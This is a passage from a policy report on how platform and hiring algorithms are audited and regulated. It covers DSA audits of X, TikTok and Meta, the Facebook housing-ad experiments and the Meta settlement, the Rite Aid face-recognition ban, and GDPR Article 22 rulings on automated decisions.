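The ten included both provisions on which FTI had reached negative conclusions. BDO still called its overall opinion "negative", although it reached no negative conclusion on any single duty and the rule it quotes in the same report requires at least one. Auditors of Facebook and Instagram also faced many investigations but gave no overall opinion. Someone who read only the overall opinions on X would see "negative" in both years and could easily miss that the criticism of its risk management had disappeared.

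The DSA lets platforms change auditors, and AliExpress did so in the same round as X. Albert thinks X chose BDO because it expected BDO to withhold its opinions. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that advises auditors not to give a conclusion on many duties under investigation. X could have had other reasons, such as price, but unlike its previous auditor, BDO did not criticise the parts of X's business under investigation.

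In December 2025, the European Commission fined X for breaching other DSA duties. It has since accepted a plan under which an outside auditor will check X's fixes. X will have less freedom in this audit because it must carry out every recommendation.

### What the auditors tested

*Beyond the Checkbox*, published in January 2026, compares the 2024 audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on a few duties that involve algorithms. The DSA requires large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling, and to let people choose when there are several options. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the settings and concluded that the settings affected them, but didn't report by how much. For Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that users could find and change the setting. KPMG reported that it couldn't get enough evidence about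 changes to TikTok's recommender over the whole audit period.

The researchers noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG had admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones despite similar difficulties. Platforms have little reason to keep records if auditors reach positive conclusions when evidence is missing. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential parts may describe more thorough tests.

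Campaign groups had complained that the option without profiling on Facebook and Instagram didn't stay switched on. EY did not report this as a problem in its audits, according to Holznagel, who thinks EY had never worked out what a genuine choice would require. An auditor could have tested it in a few minutes by choosing the option, closing the app and reopening it.

EY's report on YouTube also states that it gives no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn. The delegated regulation requires auditors to test algorithmic systems when they have reasonable doubts about compliance. Holznagel finds it hard to see how an auditor could have no doubts about recommender systems, given what researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have reported.

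The DSA also prohibits advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. EY reported that YouTube distinguished minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no error rate and didn't explain how it had checked. For Meta, "reasonable certainty" meant relying on the age users had stated. A 14-year-old who claims to be 19 would count as an adult under that definition, and the auditor would find no violation.

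The auditors also used different methods to check for advertising based on sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. EY found that YouTube didn't offer advertisers any sensitive categories to select. At Meta, EY relied partly on contracts that made advertisers responsible for the data. KPMG checked that TikTok blocked advertisements containing prohibited keywords. None of these methods would reveal indirect targeting. An advertiser who can't select "people with diabetes" may still reach many of them by choosing interests such as low-sugar recipes.

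On moderation, the auditors looked mainly at notices, deadlines and published statistics. In 2025, platforms had the most trouble with the duty to tell people who had reported a post what they had decided and how to challenge the decision. KPMG found that 43% of the conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15% a year earlier. The share of negative conclusions on the duty to give users reasons for removing their posts fell from 26% to 5%, though many of the explanations still didn't mention automation or ways to appeal. Some platforms also failed to publish the accuracy of their automated moderation in each language.

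An audit's result can depend more on the auditor's choice of method than on the platform's behaviour. Annabell's *DSA Audits* compares how eight platforms were audited on their duty to let influencers label paid posts. The only step all the auditors took was to question the platform's managers. Five checked whether viewers could see the label. Deloitte, the only auditor to report a sample size, looked at one video on LinkedIn. The auditors found all eight platforms compliant, even though X had no labelling tool and expected users to type a hashtag such as #ad.

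Some of these audits still led to improvements. EY found that people uploading videos through YouTube's mobile app couldn't use the label available on the website, and YouTube agreed to add it to the app. X rejected a recommendation to introduce a label.

### Procedures and their effects

Auditors check a procedure by asking whether the platform has a rule or tool and whether staff follow it. To test its effect, they have to find out what happens to users.

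| Duty | Check of the procedure | Test of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Offer recommendations without profiling | Users can find the setting | Accounts with different histories get similar recommendations after switching it on |
| Show minors no profiled advertisements | The platform switches off profiling for accounts with a stated age under 18 | Accounts with a stated age of 16 but different interests see a similar mix of advertisements |
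| Handle complaints about removed posts | Staff answer every complaint on time | Reviewers who don't know the platform's decisions recheck a random sample of posts |
| Reduce a systemic risk | The platform has recorded a measure against the risk | Users who randomly receive the measure suffer less harm than users who don't |

A complaints procedure can appear to work well while most wrongful removals go uncorrected. Suppose a platform's software removes a million posts in a year. Users complain about 30,000 removals, and staff answer every complaint within 72 hours and restore 12,000 posts. An auditor rechecks a random sample of 1,000 removed posts and finds that 120 broke no rule. The estimated error rate is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 14%, which implies about 120,000 wrongful removals, ten times the number of posts restored.

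Checks on procedures are still useful. They are cheaper, their results may stay valid for longer, and a platform with no complaints procedure will fail the people who need one. But an auditor who reports only on procedures should say so, so that readers don't mistake a working complaints desk for accurate moderation.

*Beyond the Checkbox* recommends adding tests with simulated users, like those that outside researchers run on TikTok. Such tests would also protect auditors from misleading information from the platform. The paper cites research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. Auditors hired under the DSA can run these tests better than outside researchers because they can compare what the simulated users see with the platform's own records.

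### Why auditors hold back

Auditors are cautious partly because nobody has settled how thorough a risk assessment must be or how much a platform must reduce a risk. EY's contract with Meta excluded opinions on how to interpret the law, and BDO made X responsible for interpretations and benchmarks. The delegated regulation partly supports this approach, because it requires auditors to define their criteria using information from the platform, including its benchmarks.

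Holznagel replies that auditors should check compliance with the DSA itself. An auditor who adopts the platform's interpretation checks only whether the platform follows its own reading of the law. He accepts that auditors, like courts, would sometimes interpret the law differently, and thinks their disagreements would help settle its meaning. FTI applied published readability tests to X's terms and conditions, which shows that an auditor can choose a benchmark and let others criticise it. Where a word such as "timely" is disputed, the auditor could also report the share of complaints answered within 24 hours and within 72 hours.

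The second reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. BDO said it couldn't design its tests of the ten provisions because it lacked enough documentation of the reasons for the Commission's proceedings. In the 2024 round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook on similar grounds, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok.

Holznagel finds no exception in Article 37 for duties under investigation. EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully, so a lack of help from the company wasn't the obstacle. An investigation should give an auditor more reason to test, because it is an outside sign that something may be wrong. The rules allow an auditor who can't reach an opinion to explain why, so a disclaimer can be legitimate. But the auditor should first run the tests that don't depend on the Commission's evidence, then report the results and what remains uncertain.

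Auditors also worry about liability. If an auditor gives a positive conclusion and the Commission later finds a violation, the auditor may face a lawsuit or a professional complaint. Albert thinks this fear motivates the industry's advice, though the stated reason is missing evidence. The fear is understandable, but the Commission makes its own legal findings, and an audit describes the evidence available at the time. BDO's report also disclaims responsibility to anyone but X, as far as the law allows.

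The Commission could resolve much of this with guidance that requires auditors to test compliance with duties under investigation and states that a later decision against a platform doesn't by itself prove the audit was careless. In late 2025 it had still not formally addressed the disclaimers.

### When the company also chooses the questions

The Digital Services Act (DSA) at least gives auditors a list of duties to check platforms against. When a developer of hiring software commissions an audit voluntarily, the developer and the auditor have to decide for themselves which questions the audit should answer.

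The US company pymetrics had job applicants play short computer games and compared their results with those of a client's existing employees. Pymetrics paid Northeastern University about $104,000 for an audit, which Christo Wilson and colleagues describe in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The researchers could examine the source code. The agreed questions included whether the software correctly applied the four-fifths rule, whether it used applicants' race or sex directly, and whether someone could get around its bias checks. The audit largely confirmed that the software worked as the company had promised.

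The audit went much deeper than an outsider could have, but it didn't cover whether the games predicted job performance. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, so it is especially important to read the conclusions alongside the agreed questions.

In January 2021 the developer HireVue announced that an audit by the consultancy ORCAA had found that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, who had read the report, objected that the audit covered only one specific use. It had not covered the facial analysis and predictions of job performance for which critics had attacked HireVue. This is a common form of audit-washing, in which a company uses an audit that may itself be sound to defend things the auditor never examined.

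A detailed public standard doesn't always prevent this problem. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, the 2026 study of audits of DNA-analysis software, found that an audit could comply with the standard without setting limits on the software's use, even though this was part of the standard's purpose. Its vague wording and undefined terms made this possible. People who write audit rules for hiring tools or platforms could avoid the same gap by requiring each report to list the situations where the system failed and the uses the auditor advises against.

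### Making auditors less dependent on their clients

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues draw on audits in fields such as finance and environmental protection. They argue that requiring audits achieves little unless the law also settles who may carry them out, what access auditors get and who oversees them.

| Change | Problem it addresses | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
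| A public body accredits auditors | Some firms lack the skill to test algorithms | Demanding entry rules may favour the large firms that already dominate |
| Auditors rotate after a fixed term | A firm may grow too close to a long-standing client | A platform that can also end the contract early can dismiss a critical auditor |
| A regulator assigns the auditor | Platforms can choose a lenient firm | The regulator has to find enough qualified firms without conflicts of interest |
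| Platforms pay into a common fund | Auditors fear losing a client's fees | The platform still has influence if it chooses the auditor |
| A public body reviews completed audits | Auditors may test too little or accept poor evidence | The review comes after publication and requires access to confidential files |

Rotating auditors would probably change little under the DSA on its own. If most of the available firms follow the same industry advice, a new auditor will withhold the same conclusions as the old one. A minimum term would be more useful than the present ten-year maximum, because it would protect auditors who criticise their clients. With a three-year minimum, FTI would still have been X's auditor in 2025.

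The best evidence for assigning auditors and paying them from a pooled fund comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 factories. For a randomly chosen group of factories, auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

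The auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much each contributed. A second engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit. A reviewer can similarly recheck a sample of removed posts, but there is no comparable measurement of whether a platform has done enough to protect elections.

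The EU could start by assigning auditors for the duties that are easiest to measure and having a second team repeat some of their tests. A platform would then gain little by looking for an auditor who was less likely to find a problem. A common fund for these audits would have some precedent, because the Commission already charges very large platforms an annual supervisory fee.

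## How regulators turn findings into changes

An auditor can tell a company what is wrong with its system but can't make the company fix it. X rejected the risk-management recommendations of the auditor it had hired and then hired a different auditor. Regulators can order changes, impose fines and compel a company to hand over evidence. They usually take years, and if they set the wrong target, the people affected may gain little.

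### Powers that hired auditors lack

The DSA entitles a platform's auditor to see all relevant data and premises, but the auditor can't enforce this right. When X didn't produce its assessment of data-related risks, the auditor, FTI, could only criticise the omission in its report. The European Commission, which supervises the very large platforms, has much stronger powers.

| Aim | Hired auditor | European Commission |
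|---|---|---|
| Get documents and data | Asks the platform and reports any refusal | Orders the platform to answer, and can fine it up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover for false or missing information. It can also question other companies |
| Inspect premises and systems | Visits by arrangement | Enters offices, copies records and can seal rooms during an inspection |
| Understand an algorithm | Interviews staff | Requires the platform to explain its algorithms and data handling, and can bring in its own experts |
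| Change the system | Recommends changes, which the platform may reject if it gives reasons | Orders the platform to end a breach, imposes temporary measures in urgent cases, or makes the platform's own promises binding |
| Punish | No power | Fines the platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and adds daily penalties if it doesn't obey |

The Commission must open formal proceedings before it can find a breach. If it thinks the platform broke the law, it issues preliminary findings, which are a kind of charge. The company can then read the Commission's file and reply. Only a later decision establishes a breach, and the company can challenge it in the EU's General Court.

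The Commission's AI Office gained similar powers in July 2026. According to Orrick, the amended AI Act makes the office the only supervisor of AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. It can demand information, inspect a company remotely or on site, and reclaim its costs when it finds a breach. A ban on AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The office should therefore be able to examine X's chatbot, Grok, under that ban while the DSA investigation continues.

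The duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. From then on, the office would probably supervise a tool built into LinkedIn that ranks job applicants. A national authority would remain responsible for the letting company's screening tool.

### The Commission's cases against X, TikTok and Meta

Only one of these three cases has led to a decision.

| | X | TikTok | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
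| Subject | Blue ticks, the advertising archive and researchers' access to public data | Repetitive recommendations in the "For You" feed | Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram |
| Legal status | Decision and €120 million fine, 5 December 2025 | Preliminary findings, 6 November 2026 | Preliminary findings, 3 December 2026 |
| Time since the case opened | 2 years | 2 years 8 months | 2 years 7 months |
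| Auditor's conclusion on the same duties | None (BDO, 2025) | None (KPMG, 2024) | None (EY, 2024) |

The Commission found that X's blue ticks misled users, because anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check. X's advertising archive lacked basic information, such as who paid for an advertisement, and the company obstructed researchers who wanted public data. Outsiders could check much of this by buying a tick or searching the archive. X's owner, Elon Musk, responded that the EU should be abolished, and the company challenged the decision in the General Court in February 2026.

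Albert points out that the Commission had still not ruled on X's management of systemic risks when it imposed the fine. FTI had reached negative conclusions on X's duties to manage those risks 15 months earlier. A hired auditor that is willing to give an opinion can therefore be much faster than a regulator.

The TikTok case concerns a feed that recommends more of whatever a user watches. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. The investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as clips about what someone eats in a day. Officials said such videos can harm young or vulnerable people when the feed shows hundreds in a row.

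The Commission also tested TikTok's safeguards. It said that the feed's methods for varying recommendations were ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The DSA auditors mostly left out such tests of effects. The investigators had internal documents, which outside researchers rarely get, so the case doesn't show that querying a system is enough to audit it, even though one official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

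The European Commission's preliminary findings cover both TikTok's risk assessment and its safeguards (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). TikTok's own assessments had identified some of the problems, but the Commission said the company hadn't analysed them properly. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want to see and less on signals such as how long they watch.

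TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). Outsiders can't yet settle the dispute, because the Commission keeps its exact test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. TikTok can examine the evidence in the Commission's file, and the Commission could let independent researchers do the same under a confidentiality agreement.

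TikTok faces two other sets of preliminary findings from 2026. In February the Commission objected to features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). TikTok called those findings "categorically false". In July the Commission objected to how TikTok protects minors' accounts.

In Meta's case, the European Commission says millions of scam advertisements generated billions of views in the EU. Many used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who seemed to have got rich from an investment. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accuses the company of failing to analyse such tactics, detect fake accounts that post scams in bulk, and give users adequate ways to report scams. The evidence came from public sources, Meta's replies to requests for information,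 and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators.

The most serious allegation is that Meta identified the risk, but it "remained largely unchanged" over the company's first four yearly risk assessments. An auditor could look for this by comparing successive assessments and asking what the company had measured in between. EY had at least two assessments to compare by its second audit of Meta.

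Meta "firmly" rejects the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Meta says it removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts linked to scams in the past year. These removals don't contradict the Commission's findings, because a company can remove many scams and still show users millions of others. Neither figure shows whether the problem is shrinking. To find out, someone would have to count the scams in random samples of the advertisements users saw each month.

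BDO, KPMG and EY withheld their conclusions on the duties in these cases, so the Commission hasn't proved any of them wrong. But the public learned little from their audits about these duties, on which the Commission thought it had enough evidence to bring charges. FTI, X's first auditor, had been willing to give conclusions on duties under investigation.

### Testing how Facebook delivers advertisements

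A case about housing advertisements in the United States shows the whole path from a test to a court order.

An advertiser on Facebook chooses the audience it wants to reach, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. It holds an auction for each free slot, based on the advertiser's bid, how likely people are to respond, and how relevant the advertisement seems to the user. A landlord who asks to reach everyone in a city may therefore reach mostly women or mostly white people without knowing it.

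In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements, changing one feature at a time. For many of the tests they created 20 separate audiences, each from a million randomly generated North American phone numbers, of which Facebook matched about 220,000 to its users. They ran the advertisements in each experiment at the same time because different people use Facebook at different hours.

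Facebook reports the sex of the people who see an advertisement but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records, which include race, to build an audience of 400,000 white voters from one group of regions and 400,000 Black voters from another. Facebook's report on where an advertisement appeared then showed roughly how many people of each race had seen it. The researchers also built a second audience with the regions reversed to check whether local differences explained the result. About 10% of deliveries fell outside the chosen regions, and the researchers couldn't infer race for those.

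| What the researchers changed | Who saw the advertisement |
|---|---|
| Daily budget | More than 55% men at very low budgets, less than 45% at high ones |
| Subject | More than 80% men for bodybuilding, more than 90% women for cosmetics |
| Type of job, in the most extreme cases | 90% men and 72% white people for the lumber industry; 85% women for supermarket cashiers; 75% Black people for taxi companies |
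| Housing advertisement | More than 72% Black people for some, about 51% for others |

The advertisements in each comparison had the same target audience. Budget affects who sees an advertisement because advertisers compete harder for some users, and a low bidder loses the auctions for them.

To find out whether the platform or its users caused the differences, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent. People saw only a white square, but software could still read the image. Facebook delivered the male and female images to significantly different audiences. People's reactions couldn't explain this, so Facebook was probably classifying the images automatically and predicting who would want to see them.

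These experiments are strong evidence of what happened to the researchers' own advertisements. The researchers paid Facebook to seek clicks, and advertisements with another goal might reach a different audience. Ali and colleagues didn't claim to know how far housing advertisements in general were skewed, or how many people missed a home because of the skew.

### The settlement and its targets

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of discrimination before these results came out in April 2019. Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system played a role. The experiments then provided public evidence of the kind Facebook had said was missing.

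The US Department of Justice sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, on 21 June 2022, and a federal court approved a settlement six days later. No court ruled on whether Meta had discriminated. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's summary of the case. It also stopped using a tool that found people who resembled a housing advertiser's existing audience.

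The main remedy was a new Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who see a housing advertisement with everyone the advertiser wanted to reach, and adjusts delivery during the campaign. Meta volunteered to use it for job and credit advertisements too.

The parties defined "variance" as the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match:

variance = ½ × Σ |a − e|

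Here a is a group's share of actual views, e is its share of the eligible audience, and Σ means adding up the differences for all groups. If women make up half the eligible audience and get 58% of the views, the variance is 8%.

The final targets required Meta to keep the variance at 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 views, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0%. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* describes these targets and the appointment of the consultancy Guidehouse as reviewer. Meta's results improved as the targets rose. The table shows the share of advertisements with at least 300 views that had a variance of 10% or less.

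| Report | Sex: target | Sex: result | Race or ethnicity: target | Race or ethnicity: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidehouse, early targets | 80.6% | 87.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Guidehouse, raised targets | 84.8% | 93.5% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| Guidehouse, final targets, May–August 2024 | 90.2% | 93.7% | 80.1% | 83.8% |

In another period under the final targets, Guidehouse reported a much narrower margin for race or ethnicity, with 81.3% of advertisements meeting a target of 80.1%.

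### What the reviewer could check

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August 2024, explains that Meta proposed the firm as reviewer and the Justice Department agreed. Guidehouse recalculated the compliance results from totals that Meta supplied and found no difference from the company's figures. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but is much weaker evidence that the totals were right. Guidehouse didn't have records of individual views from the period, so it tested the calculation on synthetic data.

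Meta estimated race from surnames and neighbourhoods and added random noise to protect privacy. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to the probability threshold Meta used to assign people to groups. It also found that some samples of the eligible audience were too small and that the calculation omitted some views. It concluded that the omissions and small samples together couldn't have changed whether Meta met its targets.

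The definition of variance is a bigger weakness, because it can hide serious differences. In the example above, an eligible man gets 28% fewer views than an eligible woman, yet the advertisement meets the 10% limit. The measure can hide even larger differences for small groups. If Black people make up 10% of the eligible audience but get only 2% of the views, the variance is 8%, which is still within the limit.

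*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), by researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California, reports experiments with real advertisements. The system reduced variance but made it more expensive to reach each person, so a landlord with a fixed budget would reach fewer people. The researchers also tested an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so the extra expense was avoidable.

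Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, explains how the targets could reward the wrong behaviour:

- They count views, not people. If 100 men each see an advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero.
- Meta could meet them by showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group, without showing it to anyone else.
- An advertisement with 1,000 views counts as much as one with a million. Suppose Meta evened out 92 small advertisements and left eight huge ones alone. It would meet the target for sex, but about 99% of the views would be unaffected.

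These faults in the settlement's terms don't prove that Meta exploited them. Ebadolahi wrote with feedback from Aleksandra Korolova, who worked on the 2019 experiments, so the criticism isn't entirely independent of the original finding. However, anyone can check the examples. A regulator could have avoided the problem by requiring each advertisement to reach a minimum number of people in each group.

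The US government confirmed in a letter to the court that the settlement would end on 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's page *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* was still dated 24 January 2025 a year later. No extension seems to have become public, and it is unclear whether Meta still uses the system for housing advertisements. A researcher could repeat the 2019 experiments to find out whether delivery is skewed again. An order like this should require the company to publish enough data for outsiders to keep checking after court supervision ends.

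### Orders that stop or restrict a system

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, which were more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Staff followed, searched or wrongly accused customers. Within five days, the system matched a single database entry more than 900 times in more than 130 shops, a problem that anyone reading the log would have noticed.

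A settlement announced in December 2023 banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years and required it to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms built from them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had ended the programme more than three years earlier. The company closed its last shops in 2025.

A ban is much easier to verify than a fairness target, because an inspector only has to check whether the system is running. It also prevents a company from keeping a model it built with improperly used data. But it removes any benefit of the system, so it best suits cases where the company can't show that the system works safely.

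In August 2026, Meta agreed to a different kind of restriction in a proposed settlement with 29 US states that had accused it of designing its platforms to hook young users. MediaPost's *Meta Settles Child Exploitation For $17.1B, Structural Remedies Too* (2026) reports that minors would get at most two hours of use a day and none between midnight and 6 am. Digital Journal's *Meta, US states agree $16.7 bn settlement in landmark teen safety case* (2026) gives a slightly lower settlement amount than MediaPost. Either amount is more than 100,000 times the penalty in the housing case. The time limits are easy to check, but they don't restrict what the algorithm recommends during the two hours.

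### Whether legal oversight makes audits work

The companies named in Gender Shades improved their products without being ordered to, but they had customers who could switch to a competitor. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one people who want stronger regulation often make, which is that audits work only when they are legally enforceable.

Facebook's users couldn't tell which housing advertisements they had missed, and the platform earned money by predicting clicks. Meta introduced its new delivery system almost four years after the 2019 experiments and only under a settlement. This is a single case, but it suggests legal pressure matters most when a fault is profitable or hidden from the people it harms.

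A legal duty does little if nobody enforces it, as New York's experience with hiring tools shows. Under the DSA, oversight has made some audits less informative, because auditors withhold conclusions when the Commission is investigating.

Better evidence on enforcement comes from environmental law. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied a US programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, and found that facilities were more likely to report if they had recently faced enforcement action. The effect may be weaker for algorithms because discrimination is harder to measure than pollution, but companies still have more reason to look for problems if they expect an inspection.

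### Delay, staff, politics and cost

A platform may change its recommender many times during an investigation of more than two years, so the evidence can describe a system that no longer exists. The Commission can act faster with its urgent powers. In April 2024 it threatened to suspend a TikTok Lite programme that rewarded people for watching videos, because TikTok had launched it in France and Spain without first assessing its risks. TikTok suspended the programme within days and made a binding promise in August to withdraw it from the EU. But stopping a new feature in two countries is much easier than redesigning an established platform's main feed.

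Regulators also have too few people to check everything. Auditors examined 23 services in 2025, and BDO's audit of X covered 75 provisions. If every audit covered that many, checking all 23 services each year would require about 1,700 conclusions. The Commission can investigate only a small share of these, so it needs auditors who are willing to report problems.

Political pressure can influence which cases a regulator brings. Albert attributes some of the Commission's caution to the expected reaction from US technology companies and the Trump administration. Weeks after the fine on X, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA. The Commission has brought major cases against US companies since then, so the pressure hasn't stopped enforcement, though it may have delayed some of it.

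The company that caused the problem doesn't always bear the full cost of compliance. On Facebook, for example, landlords paid more to reach each person. Compliance is also a heavier burden for small firms. The 2026 changes to the AI Act give companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets simpler documents and lower maximum penalties. That is a reasonable way to reduce paperwork, but a wrongful refusal harms an applicant just as much when the company is small.

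### Protecting companies that test themselves

Strong enforcement can discourage companies from looking for faults. For example, if a letting company found that its tool wrongly refused disabled applicants, those applicants could use its report in court. Companies therefore ask for some legal protection for the results of their own tests.

A case involving TikTok shows why full protection would be dangerous. Martin cites an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, about a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. He was in a control group, about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If the law had kept the review secret, the public would not know that TikTok had withheld a safeguard from millions of people. However, a company's lawyers might conclude from the case that it should keep fewer records of such experiments.

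Since 1996, US lending law has let a lender keep the results of a voluntary discrimination test out of court if it takes appropriate corrective action when the test shows a likely violation. The protection covers only tests that produce new information, such as those in which testers pose as borrowers. It excludes analyses of existing loan files, although these are often the best evidence of discrimination. The lender also loses the protection if it voluntarily shows the results to a regulator or the public, so the rule encourages lenders to fix problems but discourages them from disclosing what they found.

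Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that finds a violation through regular checks, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60 days can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. Short and Toffel found that immunity from prosecution also made facilities more likely to report violations, so protection can complement enforcement.

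A similar rule for automated decisions could require the letting company to report the fault, repair it, have someone outside the company repeat the test, and tell the refused applicants. In return, the regulator would waive the fine, and applicants couldn't use the test report in court. They could still demand the decision log, run their own analysis and claim compensation.

The company might still prefer not to test, since in the United States a large compensation claim can cost far more than a fine. But a rule that also blocked compensation would encourage the company's honesty at the expense of the refused applicants. Regulators can instead reduce the incentive to stay ignorant by requiring regular tests of systems that decide about jobs, credit or homes, and by treating a missing test as a violation in itself. The protection would then reward companies for finding problems that the required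 test would have missed.

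## What affected people can demand, and what courts add

A regulator's order usually changes how a system treats everyone, and most audits compare groups, so neither determines whether the company decided one person's case correctly. Suppose an auditor passes the hypothetical letting company's tool after finding that it refuses 12% of men and 12% of women. Each year, even with stricter matching, the tool attaches the wrong court record to about 30 applicants before an agent checks the records. If half of these applicants are men and half are women, the impact ratio stays the same, but any of the 30 could lose a flat because of somebody else's debt.

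People affected by an automated decision need to find out what the company relied on and to reach someone who can change the decision. European law gives them a right to both for some decisions. In the United States, people have depended more on lawsuits, though two states will introduce similar rights in January 2027.

### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person express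 their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Companies that supply scores used to say that someone else made the decision. In one case, a lender refused a German woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her that the lender had made the decision. It gave her the score and a rough outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

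The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) rejected SCHUFA's argument. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected people significantly, because the German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

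Without this interpretation, SCHUFA would have owed borrowers no explanation because it would not have counted as making a decision, and the bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated. The court saw a "risk of circumventing Article 22", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

The ruling doesn't set a threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, and a developer can't tell from its own records how much its customers rely on the score. An auditor can get some idea by counting how many low-scoring applicants are accepted. The letting company's tool gives 1,488 applicants a year a score below 50. If agents accept three of them, the score is effectively the decision. If they accept 500, the agents are probably deciding some cases themselves, though the auditor should check what else they looked at.

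Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other scores. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists an Austrian decision against automated credit scoring and a German order that SCHUFA explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

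### What the human reviewer has to do

A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person really takes part in it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of its fraud cases was only symbolic. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, adds that the court had no examples or figures on what happened to drivers after a first warning and a temporary block. A company that relies on human review should therefore record what its reviewers examined and how often they disagreed with the software.

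On the same day, the court ruled on a request by drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing company. They had asked about its "fraud probability score", its "earning profile" and how it allocated rides, according to WageIndicator. The court ordered Ola to explain the scores and profiles. This extends the protection well beyond dismissals, because a driver with a poor profile may get worse rides without ever receiving anything that looks like a decision.

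The Uber drivers won their case but didn't get an explanation straight away. Eurofound reports that the court held that Uber could not use trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. By October 2023 Uber had still not properly explained the dismissal of two drivers, and it owed another €4,000 for each further day of delay. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by ADCU, the drivers' union that helped bring the case, reports that the judge questioned whether the company was withholding the information deliberately.

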